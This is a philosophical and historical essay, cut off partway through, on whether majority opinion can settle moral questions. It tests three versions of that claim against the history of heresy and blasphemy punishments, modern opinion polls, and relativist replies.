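# Can majority opinion settle moral questions? The lesson of heresy and blasphemy laws

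## Three ways a majority could be the final judge of right and wrong

For centuries, courts and churches in many countries punished people, sometimes with death, for what they believed or said about God. The main offences were heresy, blasphemy and apostasy. A professed member of a religion commits heresy by holding to a belief that its authorities have condemned as false. Blasphemy is speech or conduct that people take to insult God or something a religion counts as sacred, and an outsider can commit it as easily as a believer. Apostasy is leaving one's religion. In many countries most people now think it wrong to punish any of these. If most people once thought it right, public opinion has reversed itself on a grave moral question, and the reversal bears on the old philosophical problem of whether majority agreement can settle what is right and wrong.

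In an imaginary town of a thousand adults, a man has cursed God in the marketplace, and nine hundred of the adults approve of flogging him for it. A visitor asks whether the flogging is right. A townsman replies that nine people in ten think so, and that this settles it.

He could mean that the town's approval makes the flogging right. He could mean that the approval shows that the flogging is right, as a good witness's testimony shows what happened. Or he could mean that the town gets to decide, correctly or not.

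### The constitutive claim

The constitutive claim is that an act is right because the majority approves of it. There would then be no separate fact for the nine hundred to get right or wrong, because their approval would be what makes the flogging right. If 450 of them turned against it overnight, the flogging would become wrong, even though the man, the curse and the whip had not changed.

The anthropologist Ruth Benedict, in *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934), came close to this when she called morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits". The sociologist William Graham Sumner had already written that in the folkways, his word for a people's customs, "whatever is, is right", a line quoted in the *Review of Folkways by William Graham Sumner* (1907). His reason was that the folkways carry the authority of the ancestors' ghosts. Tradition is a different foundation from a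 headcount, because the living may no longer agree with their ancestors. In *The Mores of the Present and the Future*, Sumner tied morals to what most living people do, describing the mores as "always the ways of the great masses". He added that a select minority may judge otherwise, and that its judgment may make the mores of a later age. Oddly, the constitutive claim then implies that the hundred people who object to the flogging are wrong today but will become right if they win over another 401, without having noticed anything their neighbours missed.

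The constitutive claim is narrower than moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) lists the "traditions, convictions, or practices" of a group as possible standards. Under the constitutive claim, the standard is the convictions of the majority. A relativist could instead use the town's traditions as the standard and conclude that nine hundred people have misread them.

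Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes. Philosophers also use the term more loosely, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes minimal realism, the view that some moral claims are true, from robust realism, which adds that moral facts are objective. Only robust realism contradicts the constitutive claim. A minimal realist could say that the approval of the nine hundred makes "the flogging is right" true.

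In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for definitions of moral words, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) sets out. Moore argued that if someone defines "good" as "conforms to the rules in force in our society", people can still sensibly ask whether a thing that conforms to those rules is good, whereas nobody who understands the word "triangle" asks whether a triangle has three sides. By the same test, a townswoman who says "I know most of us approve, but is it right?" is not confused about the meaning of "right". This counts against the idea that "right" *means* "approved by the majority". It doesn't refute the constitutive claim, because the two might still turn out to be the same thing, just as water turned out to be H2O although people could once sensibly ask whether it was.

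### The evidential claim

The evidential claim treats approval as evidence of some further fact that determines whether the flogging is right, such as God's law or the harm a curse does. The nine hundred are like witnesses to that fact. Similarly, when nine out of ten doctors say a leg is broken, their agreement is a good reason to splint it, though it isn't what makes the leg broken.

Some people claim that the majority cannot be wrong, so its approval is conclusive evidence that something is right. Others make the weaker claim that the majority is usually the best available guide to right and wrong.

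Jean-Jacques Rousseau came closest to the strong version in the chapter *Voting* of *The Social Contract* (1762), though even he did not think every majority must be right. He argued that when an assembly votes on a law, it is judging whether the proposal conforms to the general will, meaning the will that all citizens share as members of the community. Each voter gives an opinion on that question, and the count reveals the answer. A citizen on the losing side therefore learns "neither more nor less than that I was mistaken". But this reasoning holds, Rousseau added, only while the majority still has all the qualities of the general will. In an earlier chapter, *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, he had also said that only the general will is infallible. The people's deliberations can go wrong, because the people "is often deceived".

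In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), the philosopher David Estlund objects that Rousseau asks the losers of a vote for more than obedience. They must also judge the law to be right, even though it still seems wrong to them, because the vote is supposed to be a reliable indicator of what is right. Estlund thinks reasonable citizens may refuse to surrender their moral judgment on important matters in this way.

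The weak version has a wider following. Alexis de Tocqueville, a Frenchman who visited the United States in the 1830s, offered an explanation in *Democracy in America*. People who regard one another as equals have little reason to defer to any particular neighbour. But if everyone has the same means of judging, it seems to follow that "the greater truth should go with the greater number". Tocqueville was describing a habit of mind he saw in America, and it worried him. He expected faith in public opinion to become "a species of religion", with the majority as its prophet.

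Unlike the strong version, the weak one allows for mistakes. If the town's majority judged fifty moral questions and got forty-five right, it would be an excellent guide, but the flogging could still be one of the five it got wrong. The best guide also only has to be better than the others. If the majority is right six times in ten and the priests and magistrates are right five times in ten, the majority is the best guide, but anyone who relies on it will still often be wrong.

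What a count of opinions can show also depends on whom it covers and how freely they speak. Majority opinion is what more than half of a stated group believes, whether or not anyone has counted. The group has to be stated because nine in ten people in a town may be a small minority of the surrounding province. Consensus is agreement so wide that dissent is rare or unheard. The town might appear to have a consensus if the other tenth kept quiet, perhaps for fear of the whip.

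Rousseau illustrated this problem with a story from the Roman historian Tacitus about senators under the emperor Otho, who cursed Otho's rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that Vitellius could never find out what each of them had said. Tocqueville noticed a milder form of the problem in America, where people argued freely until the majority had made up its mind, after which even its opponents fell into "a submissive silence".

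### The authority claim

The authority claim is that the majority is entitled to decide what the town will do, whether or not it decides rightly. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives a classic defence. Locke argues that people who form a community agree to act as one body, which can move only one way at a time. It must therefore go where the greater force carries it, and for Locke that force is the consent of the majority. Waiting for everyone's consent would be hopeless, since illness and business keep some people away from the assembly and those who come disagree. Locke allowed a community to expressly choose a threshold higher than a bare majority. His argument does not require the majority to be wiser than the minority.

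In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund rejects the inference from "I know best what to do" to "I should rule", which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". He replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The reverse inference also fails, since the town may have the authority to rule and still be wrong.

Estlund models democratic authority on the jury. After a proper trial, the jailer has a duty to hold the person the jury convicted, and the neighbours have a duty not to punish the one it acquitted. Within limits, these duties remain even when the jury got the facts wrong. But authority still depends partly on accuracy. If juries settled guilt at random, it would be hard to see why jailers should heed them. Democratic procedures must likewise be better than a coin toss at reaching good decisions, in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. This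 demands much less than the evidential claim does. Estlund allows that other procedures might be more accurate, and he leaves citizens free to form their own opinions about justice from whatever sources they think best.

Tocqueville made a similar distinction. When he refused to obey an unjust law, he wrote, he did not contest "the right which the majority has of commanding". He was appealing from the majority of one people to the majority of mankind, which he believed had sanctioned the general law of justice.

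Three people in the town could each hold a different one of these claims and reject the other two. The miller holds only the constitutive claim. She thinks the majority's approval makes the flogging right, but denies that it is evidence of rightness, because she thinks there is no further fact for it to be evidence of. On her view, anyone who knows the count can tell whether the flogging is right, but only because the approval makes it so. She can also deny that the majority is entitled to decide, provided that most of the town approves of leaving punishments to the bishop, since by her own standard the bishop should then decide.

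The schoolmaster accepts only the evidential claim. He believes that God's law determines whether the flogging is right, and that his neighbours' agreement is the best available evidence of what that law requires. He also believes that only the magistrate may order a flogging, however many people want one.

The doctor holds only the authority claim. She thinks the flogging is cruel and her neighbours are poor judges of such things. But she still thinks the town has the right to make its own laws, so she will speak against this one at the next assembly rather than break the man out of his cell.

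### The argument from heresy and blasphemy

Critics of majority opinion can draw a five-step argument from the history of religious punishment. In this argument, "we" means people living now in societies where most people reject such punishment.

1. Majorities once approved of punishing people for heresy and blasphemy.
2. Those majorities were wrong.
3. So a majority can be wrong on a serious moral question.
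4. We are not relevantly different from them.
5. So our own majority may be seriously wrong now.

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan G. Williams (2015) makes a similar argument. Crusaders, inquisitors and conquistadors killed and tortured in the name of a God whom they called good, and Williams doubts that so many people were pretending. If sincere people can have horrific moral blind spots, we may have some too. Williams then argues that we probably do, because nearly every other society has had them and we are "in much the same epistemic situation". His argument concerns whole societies and draws on slavery, conquest and the oppression of women, while the five steps concern majorities in particular and rest on one kind of wrong.

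Step 3 follows deductively. If a majority approved of burning heretics, and was wrong about this serious moral question, then majorities can be wrong about such questions, because one actual case is enough to show that it is possible.

Step 5 is an induction, so the earlier steps could all be true and the conclusion still false. As Williams concedes, some generation might finally have the true values. The word "may" in step 5 is also ambiguous. If it means only that error is conceivable, step 3 has nearly established that already. The argument is interesting if "may" means a chance large enough to worry about, but that reading depends on step 4. Anyone who believes in moral progress, meaning change for the better in moral belief or practice, is likely to dispute that step.

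Step 3 refutes the strong evidential claim, that a majority cannot be wrong, because majorities have been wrong. It doesn't refute the weak version, because a guide that is usually right can sometimes be wrong. Step 5 threatens the weak version by lowering the confidence anyone should place in what most people now think. But it doesn't establish a better guide, so majority opinion could still be the best one available, though worse than people suppose.

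Step 3 also contradicts the constitutive claim, but defenders of that claim will reject step 2. If approval makes an act right, the majorities that approved of punishing heretics were not wrong. Defenders must then also say that the flogging in the marketplace is right for as long as the nine hundred approve of it. Williams accepts that a relativist can reject the argument at this step and addresses it mainly to fellow moral realists.

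The authority claim is the least vulnerable to the argument. A jailer must follow a jury's verdict even if it is mistaken, and a town may be entitled to make its laws even if it is wrong. The argument does apply where people base authority on wisdom, as in Tocqueville's account of America, where the majority believed its superior intelligence gave it the right to govern. Estlund would also have a problem if majorities turned out to judge moral questions no better than a coin toss. Neither conclusion affects Locke's defence, which never relied on the majority being right.

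## Whether most people supported punishing heresy and blasphemy

The argument from heresy and blasphemy begins with the historical claim that majorities once approved of punishing these offences. The punishments certainly happened, but it is harder to find out how many people approved of them, because pollsters did not ask about such things until the twentieth century, more than a hundred years after Europe's last execution for heresy.

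### The punishments

Medieval Europe's first recorded burning of heretics took place at Orléans in 1022. King Robert II of France condemned more than a dozen people, most of them clergy, who reportedly denied that baptism washes away sin. According to a monk of Chartres writing some decades later, the queen stood at the church door to keep the common people from killing the prisoners inside. The historian A. S. Turberville mentions in *Mediæval Heresy & the Inquisition* (1920) that the authorities also dug up a heretic who had died three years before.

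From the 1230s the popes appointed inquisitors to find heretics and bring them back to the faith. The inquisitors burned fewer people than their reputation suggests. Turberville gives figures for Bernard Gui, an exceptionally vigorous inquisitor at Toulouse, who passed 613 sentences between 1308 and 1323. About half (307) were prison terms, and another 143 required people to wear crosses on their clothes. Gui handed 45 people over to the secular authorities for burning.

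In 1401 the English Parliament passed a statute against the Lollards, who followed the Oxford theologian John Wycliffe. It required sheriffs and mayors to burn obstinate heretics in a high place in front of the people, to frighten others. Protestants burned heretics too. In 1553 the city council of Geneva, with the support of the reformer John Calvin, burned Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician who rejected the Trinity and infant baptism.

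Thomas Aikenhead, a student of about twenty, was the last person executed for blasphemy in Britain. The authorities in Edinburgh hanged him in 1697 after fellow students testified that he had called theology ill-invented nonsense. Spain last executed someone for heresy in 1826. A church board in Valencia found that Cayetano Ripoll, a schoolmaster who believed in God but not in Christian revelation, had taught his views to his pupils, and the civil authorities hanged him.

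A king, a parliament, a city council and several courts made these decisions. None of them measured public opinion, so historians have had to infer it from what people did.

### Signs of popular support

The best-known evidence that ordinary people wanted heretics dead comes from Soissons in northern France, around 1114. Guibert de Nogent, the abbot of a nearby monastery, took part in the case and described it in his *Autobiography* (English translation 1925). Neighbours had accused two brothers of heresy, one an illiterate man named Clement. When the bishop questioned them, they gave orthodox answers but admitted to holding meetings outside the church. The witnesses against them had not come, so Guibert advised the bishop to use a trial by water. Clement floated "like a stick", which counted as proof of guilt. The crowd in the church, larger than anyone there could remember, was overjoyed.

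The second brother confessed but did not repent. The bishop imprisoned both brothers and two other heretics who had come to watch. The clergy then left for a council at Beauvais to ask other bishops what to do. While they were away, people who feared that the clergy would be too lenient seized the prisoners and burned them outside the city. Guibert thought this showed "a righteous zeal".

The people who did this clearly did not need the clergy to push them. But Guibert doesn't say how many there were, and a few dozen people could have done it. He was also not a neutral witness. He had recommended the ordeal himself, and he repeated a tale that such heretics threw a baby through flames until it died and baked the ashes into bread. Even in his account, the brothers had some sympathisers, since people came to their meetings and Clement had won over a lady.

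The historian R. W. Southern thought the contrast between clergy and people was common. In a 1970 passage quoted in R. I. Moore's *Popular Violence and Popular Heresy in Western Europe, c1000-1179* (1984), he judged that church authorities were on the whole "less prone to violence, even against unbelievers, than the people whom they ruled". He still held the authorities responsible for some terrible cruelty, above all in the Albigensian Crusade, which Pope Innocent III launched against the heretics of southern France in 1209. But his comparison doesn't establish that most people approved of burning heretics, because a town could have a violent mob and a mild bishop while most of its people wanted no part in either the heresy or the burning.

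Turberville comes closer to claiming that a majority supported punishment. He argues that medieval intolerance reflected public opinion as well as church authority, because people thought heresy endangered society much as treason or counterfeiting did. The ordinary layman, in his account, saw the heretic as quarrelsome, dangerous and probably immoral. He therefore rejects as unhistorical the old Protestant picture of a Church that forced persecution on unwilling or indifferent laypeople. He is equally critical of Catholic writers who played down the Church's influence, because he thinks the clergy's teaching did a great deal to form public opinion. A majority could still have held an opinion it learned from the clergy, though that origin may greatly affect how much weight the opinion deserves.

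Some details in his book support him. He quotes a thirteenth-century church council's decree forbidding people to mock penitents who wore crosses for heresy, or to exclude them from ordinary business. The council worried that such treatment would drive converts back into heresy. Since councils seldom forbade things that nobody did, some laypeople were evidently punishing former heretics more than the Church wanted. Turberville also attributes the practice of digging up dead heretics partly to popular feeling, since people thought it scandalous for a heretic to lie in consecrated ground.

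But he mostly reasons from what he takes to have been the medieval outlook, and, as he points out, the evidence for that outlook is seriously flawed. Nearly everything that survives about medieval heresy comes from its enemies: theologians who denounced it, inquisitors who wrote manuals on it, and clerks who took notes at trials. These writers had strong reason to present their own view as everyone's.

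### Signs that rulers and clergy led

Moore became the best-known opponent of the view that ordinary people drove persecution. In *The Formation of a Persecuting Society* (1987), he argued that princes, bishops and the educated clerks who served them made persecution a regular part of European government between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, as they built new institutions and extended their own power. In Moore's account, they treated heretics, Jews and lepers in strikingly similar ways, which would be a strange coincidence if each persecution had come from a separate popular hatred.

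Moore had already pointed out in 1984 that medieval observers and most modern historians agreed that dissident preachers could win intense popular devotion, partly because people resented the clergy's demands and abuses. The Church found the preachers threatening because of this devotion. A public that flocked to hear heretics was presumably not united in wanting to burn them, though their supporters and those who wanted them burned may have been different people, or the same people in different years.

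Historians can also confuse laypeople with the people as a whole. Around 1028 a group of heretics died in a fire at Milan, and the historian Bernard Hamilton attributed their deaths to "the people". Moore calls this a mistake in a footnote. The Milanese chronicler Landulf Senior had attributed the deaths to the city's leading laymen, who acted against the archbishop's wishes. As at Soissons, laypeople committed violence that the Church did not want, but those at Milan were a small and powerful group.

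Local politics could save heretics as well as get them killed. In *Medieval Heresies*, Caesarius of Heisterbach, a thirteenth-century German monk, describes two Waldensians, members of a movement of lay preachers, who came to the cathedral at Metz. The bishop denounced them when he recognised them, but he could not use force because powerful citizens had taken their side. Caesarius attributed the citizens' support to hatred of the bishop, who had expelled their dead relative, a usurer, from the church, and not to a belief in toleration. If he was right, their protection of the Waldensians is no better evidence of their views on heresy than the burning at Milan is of the views of ordinary Milanese.

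Complaints about inquisitors are similarly ambiguous. Turberville quotes one from Languedoc, the region of southern France where the Cathar heresy was strongest. It reports a loud outcry from faithful subjects against an inquisitor who began his inquiries with arrests and torture and called people heretics as he pleased. The complainants objected to his treatment of people he had accused falsely or without good grounds, but they could still have wanted real heretics burned.

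Turberville believed that heretics were a majority in Languedoc. Later historians have put their numbers much lower. Even so, most people in Latin Christendom might have approved of punishing heretics while most people around Toulouse did not.

The most direct evidence of tolerance among common people comes from later centuries and from the Inquisition's files. In *All Can Be Saved* (2008), the historian Stuart Schwartz collected hundreds of cases from Spain, Portugal and their American colonies in which ordinary people said that each person could be saved in his own faith. These statements came to inquisitors' attention because they contradicted the Church's teaching.

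Carlos Eire, another historian of the period, has urged caution about Schwartz's numbers and sources. A few hundred cases over centuries and two empires are a tiny share of the millions of people who lived there. The files are not a random sample, and they record what people admitted or were accused of, under pressure in both cases. Perhaps only a handful of eccentrics held this view, or perhaps a great many people did, and only the careless said so where an informer could hear.

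Believing that all can be saved removes one common reason for punishing heretics, that they led other souls to hell. But someone who sincerely believed this might still have wanted the law to punish heretics for other reasons, such as keeping the peace. So Schwartz's cases refute the idea that everyone in these societies thought alike, but they can't show what most people thought about punishment.

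### How fear hides dissent

In the imaginary town, nine hundred of the thousand adults say they approve of flogging the man who cursed God. Suppose only four hundred of them mean it. The other five hundred think the flogging is cruel, but they have seen how the town treats anyone who speaks up for a blasphemer. A visitor who asked every adult would find 90% in favour, when the true figure was 40%. The five hundred would also overestimate support, because each assumes the neighbours are sincere and so believes that hardly anyone else disagrees.

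The people who punished heresy created these conditions on purpose. England's statute of 1401 stated that burnings should frighten others. Turberville describes the public ceremony at which inquisitors announced their sentences. It opened with a sermon, after which the inquisitor granted everyone present an indulgence, a remission of punishment for sins. He then excommunicated anyone who had obstructed the Inquisition's work. A large crowd at such a ceremony therefore doesn't show that its members approved. Some will have come for the indulgence, and some because their neighbours might notice if they stayed away.

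Caesarius's account of the Albigensian Crusade shows how killing dissenters could leave a population that appeared to agree about religion. When the crusaders took the town of Béziers, they could not tell Catholics from heretics and asked the abbot who led them what to do. The abbot feared that heretics would pretend to be Catholics to save their lives and return to their heresy once the army had gone. He is said to have told the soldiers to kill everyone, because God would know his own. At another town, near Toulouse, all but 450 of the inhabitants said they were willing to return to the faith, and the crusaders burned or hanged those who refused.

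Critics took precautions even in places where no army threatened them. Sebastian Castellio, a scholar in Basel, responded to the burning of Servetus within months with a book against killing heretics, which he published under a false name.

Fear makes the surviving evidence weaker, but it does not show that a silent majority opposed the punishments. Frightened opponents would be expected to stay silent, as would people who approved and saw nothing to discuss, and people who never thought about heretics at all.

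The record supports the claim that the public widely accepted the punishment of heretics in much of medieval and early modern Europe. Laypeople denounced their neighbours, testified against them, guarded them and lit the fires, and in a few places crowds went further than the clergy wanted. Open opposition to the principle of punishing heresy was rare. This looks like a consensus, but historians cannot tell from the record whether dissent was rare or only unheard.

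Even so, majorities probably approved in most of these places. One reason to think so is that religious dissenters also punished heresy when they came to power. If large numbers of people had quietly rejected such punishment, the persecuted groups, at least, would be expected to abolish it when they had the chance. But Protestants in Geneva burned Servetus even though their fellow Protestants were being burned in France. Nobody can say exactly how probable majority approval was, or name a medieval town where more than half the people demonstrably approved.

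### American opinion since 1954

Opinion polls provide direct evidence of what the public supported, though they cover milder measures than burning. For the *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties Study, 1954*, the American sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed a national cross-section of the public and, separately, a sample of community leaders such as mayors and union presidents. The General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, has repeated some of his questions since 1972.

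One set of questions concerns a person who is "against all churches and religion". Respondents were asked whether he should be allowed to give a speech against churches and religion in their community, whether he should be allowed to teach in a college, and whether they would favour removing his book against religion from the public library if someone wanted it taken out. *Trends in Support for Civil Liberties* (Smith 2011) combines the two surveys. The table gives the percentage who took the tolerant side in four of the years.

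| Year | Let him speak | Let him teach | Keep his book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 37 | 12 | 35 |
| 1972 | 66 | 41 | 61 |
| 1989 | 72 | 52 | 68 |
| 2010 | 76 | 60 | 74 |

In 1954, only about a third of Americans would have let an opponent of religion give a speech in their town, and only one in eight would have let him teach in a college. By 2010, solid majorities would have allowed both. About three quarters of the rise in support for allowing the speech had happened by 1972. Support for letting him teach took much longer to grow and did not reach a majority in the survey until 1989.

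Majority opinion did reverse between these surveys, which asked the same country about the same kind of person, but this is not quite the reversal that the argument describes. Someone who would have stopped the speech in 1954 might have been horrified at the idea of flogging the speaker. An opponent of all religion also need not be a heretic or a blasphemer, because he may never have belonged to a church and may criticise religion without insulting anything sacred.

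The leaders Stouffer surveyed in 1954 were more tolerant than the public, and about twice as many of them would have permitted speeches against religion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Liberties Upheld More by Community*. Younger and better-educated people were also more tolerant than others, while churchgoers were less tolerant. Southern saw a similar gap between medieval church authorities and the people they ruled, but we can infer little about twelfth-century bishops from modern mayors and union presidents.

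The trend seems to have stalled or slipped recently. In the raw counts for the General Social Survey's teaching question (*colath*), about 69% of respondents in 2021 would have let the opponent of religion teach, compared with about 62% (1,380 of 2,242) in 2024. The 2021 figure may be a little misleading, because the pandemic forced the survey to move mostly online that year. But the 2018 figure, from before the change, was also higher than the 2024 one, at about 65%. On the question about speeches, Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life, looked at the data up to 2022 and found a general rise until 2018 and then a modest decline, which seemed to come from a five-point drop among people on the political right.

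Levine also points out that people can tolerate speech either because they believe that even bad speech should be legal or because they don't think the speech is bad. If Americans stopped minding attacks on religion, they could have come to accept such speech without learning anything about tolerance.

The answers about other speakers help to separate the two explanations. Support for letting a racist speak fell from 62% in 1976 to 58% in 2010, while support for letting an opponent of religion speak rose by 11 points. If belief in free speech for everyone had grown, support for letting the racist speak should have risen too. Levine and Smith both suggest that growing disapproval of racism cancelled out this effect, and Levine is fairly confident that Americans did become more committed to free speech in general. That may be right, but it means that the commitment has limits. In 2010 only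 41% would have allowed a speech by a Muslim clergyman who preached hatred of the United States. Smith concludes that many people do not treat these liberties as absolute rights, but first consider who would be using them.

### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually permissive about speech that offends believers. In Pew Research Center's *The Boundaries of Free Speech and a Free Press* (2015), 77% of Americans said people should be able to make statements that offend the respondent's own religion, compared with 64% of Canadians, 62% of Australians and 59% of Filipinos.

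*Who Cares About Free Speech* (2021), an international survey from February 2021 by The Future of Free Speech, included a question about statements that offend religion and found more support for free speech in Western countries than elsewhere. According to the magazine Reason, majorities in 14 countries, including Egypt, Russia and Turkey, thought that the government should be able to prevent statements "offensive to your religion and beliefs". Respondents were not asked about punishment, but a government can hardly prevent such statements without penalties for people who make them.

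The survey's next edition, *Who in The World Supports Free Speech* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025), shows that support for free speech depends heavily on how the question is worded. Majorities in all 33 countries supported free speech in general (The Future of Free Speech, 2025), but support was lower and more divided for statements that offend the respondent's own religion. Overall support had fallen considerably in the United States, Israel and Japan since 2021. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, tolerance for speech offensive to their religion was down 14 points, according to another article in Reason. Younger people were more tolerant than their elders in Stouffer's day, but each new generation will not necessarily be more permissive than the last.

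The strongest evidence of a majority in favour of severe punishment concerns apostasy. For a 2013 report on the world's Muslims, the Pew Research Center asked whether people who leave Islam should face the death penalty. News reports often misstate the results, because Pew put the question only to Muslims who had said they wanted sharia, or Islamic law, to be the official law of their country. In Egypt 74% of Muslims wanted this, and 86% of that group, not of all Egyptian Muslims, favoured death for apostates.

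In Egypt, 74% of Muslims wanted sharia, and 86% of those favoured the death penalty for apostasy. So at least about 64% of all Egyptian Muslims favoured it, even if all the others were opposed. In Pakistan the figures were 84% and 76%, which also gives a minimum of about 64%. Since the great majority of people in both countries are Muslims, more than half of all adults there probably approved of executing apostates. Support for sharia did not always come with support for these executions. In Indonesia, 72% of Muslims wanted sharia, about as many as in Egypt, but only 18% of those favoured the death penalty for apostasy, or roughly 13% of all Indonesian Muslims.

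The interviews in Egypt and Pakistan took place in 2011, so opinion may have changed since then. People may also have hidden their real views from the interviewers, as in the imaginary town, and in a country where apostates are in danger, that pressure would inflate the figures. Still, the interviews measured stated opinion in a defined population, and no one has such a measurement for medieval Soissons. They concern apostasy, while the first step of the argument mentions heresy and blasphemy, but they are stronger evidence than the events in France in 1114 that a majority can approve of killing people over religion. The word "once" in the first step is also misleading, because some of these majorities may still exist.

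### The laws that remain

Laws against religious offences are common too. Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* found that 79 of 198 countries and territories had laws or policies against blasphemy, and 22 had laws against apostasy. Blasphemy laws were most common in the Middle East and North Africa, where 18 of 20 countries had one. Fourteen countries in Europe and 12 in the Americas also had blasphemy laws, but none in either region had a law against apostasy.

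The penalties ranged from fines to death. Pew named seven countries where blasphemy could carry a death sentence: Afghanistan, Brunei, Iran, Mauritania, Nigeria, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Pakistani courts sentenced at least 17 people to death for blasphemy in 2019, although the state has never executed anyone for it.

A law is weak evidence of what people think. New Zealand kept its blasphemy law until 2019, even though, according to local media, nobody had enforced it since 1922. The law's survival is no reason to think that most New Zealanders wanted to punish blasphemers in 2018. Pakistan's blasphemy laws date from British rule, so their origin is little evidence of Pakistani opinion. But when Pakistan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Asia Bibi, a Christian woman who had faced execution for blasphemy, violent protesters called for her death. As at Soissons, some people wanted more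 severity than the authorities did, but a crowd doesn't show what most people wanted.

Several countries have abolished their blasphemy laws. Irish voters removed the offence from their constitution in 2018, and Greece repealed its law in 2019. According to the National Secular Society, a British campaign group, England and Wales abolished theirs in 2008 and Scotland followed with an act of 2021. The group complains that Northern Ireland has kept its law.

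Other countries have moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 Brunei brought into force a law allowing death sentences for leaving Islam. Pew Research Center's *More Countries Had Elevated Levels of Social Hostilities Involving Religion in 2023* (2026) scores countries on how far governments restrict religion, from bans on religious clothing to interference with worship. The median score on its ten-point scale rose from 1.8 in 2007 to 3.0 in 2023. The report also measures hostility by private people and groups, which was high or very high in 55 countries in 2023, up from 45 the year before. Both scores cover much more than punishment for blasphemy or apostasy. Attacks on Jews or Jehovah's Witnesses can raise a country's hostility score, as can a civil war that destroys churches and mosques.

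Two other Pew figures are more relevant. Humanists UK's *Freedom to leave or change religion under growing threat, Pew data shows* (2026) reports that people used violence or threats to enforce religious norms in 94 countries in 2023, up from 76 a year earlier, and that 45 governments now restrict conversion from one religion to another, up from 31 in 2007. Humanists UK campaigns on behalf of non-religious people, and its cases have included Mubarak Bala, the former president of the Nigerian Humanist Association. Police arrested him in 2020 over Facebook posts that others considered blasphemous, and a court later sentenced him to 24 years in prison. He was released in 2024.

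## Whether those majorities were wrong or only different

Step 2 of the argument from heresy and blasphemy is that the majorities who approved of these punishments were wrong. Most people today would agree, but an argument about whether majorities are reliable can't rely on that agreement, since most people in Geneva in 1553 would probably have rejected the claim.

### The contradiction argument

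Step 3, that a majority can be wrong on a serious moral question, doesn't require deciding which majority was wrong. In the imaginary town, nine hundred of the thousand adults approve of flogging the man who cursed God. Suppose that sixty years later, nine hundred of the town's thousand adults think the flogging was wrong. The flogging can't have been both right and wrong, so one of the two majorities must be mistaken.

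Someone with no opinion about the flogging can accept this argument. Someone who thinks that blasphemers deserve to be flogged and that modern people are too lenient can accept it too, but would say that the present majority is the mistaken one.

The contradiction argument doesn't show how often majorities are wrong. When majority opinion on a question reverses, at most one of the two majorities was right, but critics of majority opinion chose heresy and blasphemy laws as their example because opinion on them had reversed. Most people in both periods presumably thought it was wrong to poison a well, and the argument gives no reason to doubt them.

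It also works only if the two majorities are judging the same proposition. A medieval townsman who said rulers may kill heretics might have meant rulers whose kingdoms would fall apart without a shared faith. A modern voter who says rulers may not kill heretics might be thinking of a stable country with many religions. Both could be right. The American polls on opponents of religion have this weakness, because respondents in 1954 and 2010 were judging what to allow in their own communities at the time. Someone who feared in 1954 that atheists were working for the Soviet Union and someone polled in 2010 could have given different answers without contradicting each other.

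We can avoid this problem by asking about a single act. In 1903, Genevan admirers of John Calvin put up a stone near where the city had burned Michael Servetus 350 years earlier. In its inscription they honoured Calvin but condemned the burning as an error of his century. They were judging the same act that the city council had ordered. They were not a majority, but most people today would presumably agree with them.

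Perhaps the word "wrong" has changed its meaning. In *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, Nicholas Smyth discusses a theory on which certain basic and obvious judgments fix the meaning of moral words. People who make radically different judgments would then have different concepts and would be talking past one another. But Smyth points out that they could not agree with one another either. On this theory, a modern follower of Aristotle could not accept anything in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Calvin's Genevans thought it wrong to rob and murder travellers, and it is hard to believe that we only seem to agree with them about that.

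### Right for their own society

A moral relativist has a better reply: the burning was right relative to the standards of Geneva in 1553 and wrong relative to the standards of Geneva today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a case in which one person says something is illegal, another says it isn't, and both are correct because they live in different countries. If moral claims work the same way, neither majority has to be mistaken.

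This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the disagreement. The Genevans of 1903 thought they were condemning what the council had done. On the relativist's account, they were saying only that it was wrong by their own standards, and Calvin could have agreed with that without changing his mind. The relativist can answer that people misunderstand their own moral language and ought to think of it in relative terms. But that is a proposal to change how people think, and it needs a better defence than that it spares past majorities from having been wrong.

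Relativists who take the majority's convictions as the moral standard, which is the constitutive claim, have the most awkward position. On their view, Sebastian Castellio, the Basel scholar who condemned the burning of Servetus, would have been wrong by definition for as long as most people disagreed with him. However good his reasons looked, his conclusion would have been false, and the only relevant evidence would have been a headcount he knew he would lose. Anyone he persuaded would also have been wrong until his side became the majority.

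The relativist must also say whose majority counts. Geneva was a small Protestant city in a mostly Catholic western Christendom, and Catholics considered Calvin himself a heretic. If Geneva's standards decide the matter, it was right to burn Servetus, but if western Christendom's do, it might have been right to burn Calvin as well. Servetus himself was a Spaniard passing through Geneva after escaping from a Catholic prison in France. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people belong to several groups at once, such as religions and nations, and that there is no objective way to determine which of them moral truth is relative to. Choosing the group is itself a moral decision, so a relativist can't settle it just by looking up what a group believes.

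A relativist also has trouble comparing the two codes. When Geneva stopped burning people for heresy, it improved by today's standards but got worse by those of 1553, and a relativist has no third set of standards with the authority to decide between them. The American judge Richard Posner, whom Smyth quotes, accepts this and concludes that "no useful meaning can be given to the expression 'moral progress'". Many people drawn to relativism because it seems tolerant would be unhappy to learn that, on this view, the end of religious executions doesn't count as progress.

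### A society's deeper standards

Relativists can avoid some of these problems by making moral truth depend on a society's fundamental standards rather than on what its members currently think those standards imply. A majority can then be wrong, much as most speakers of a language can be wrong about one of its grammatical rules. Smyth thinks every viable form of relativism leaves some gap of this kind between what people believe and what makes their beliefs true.

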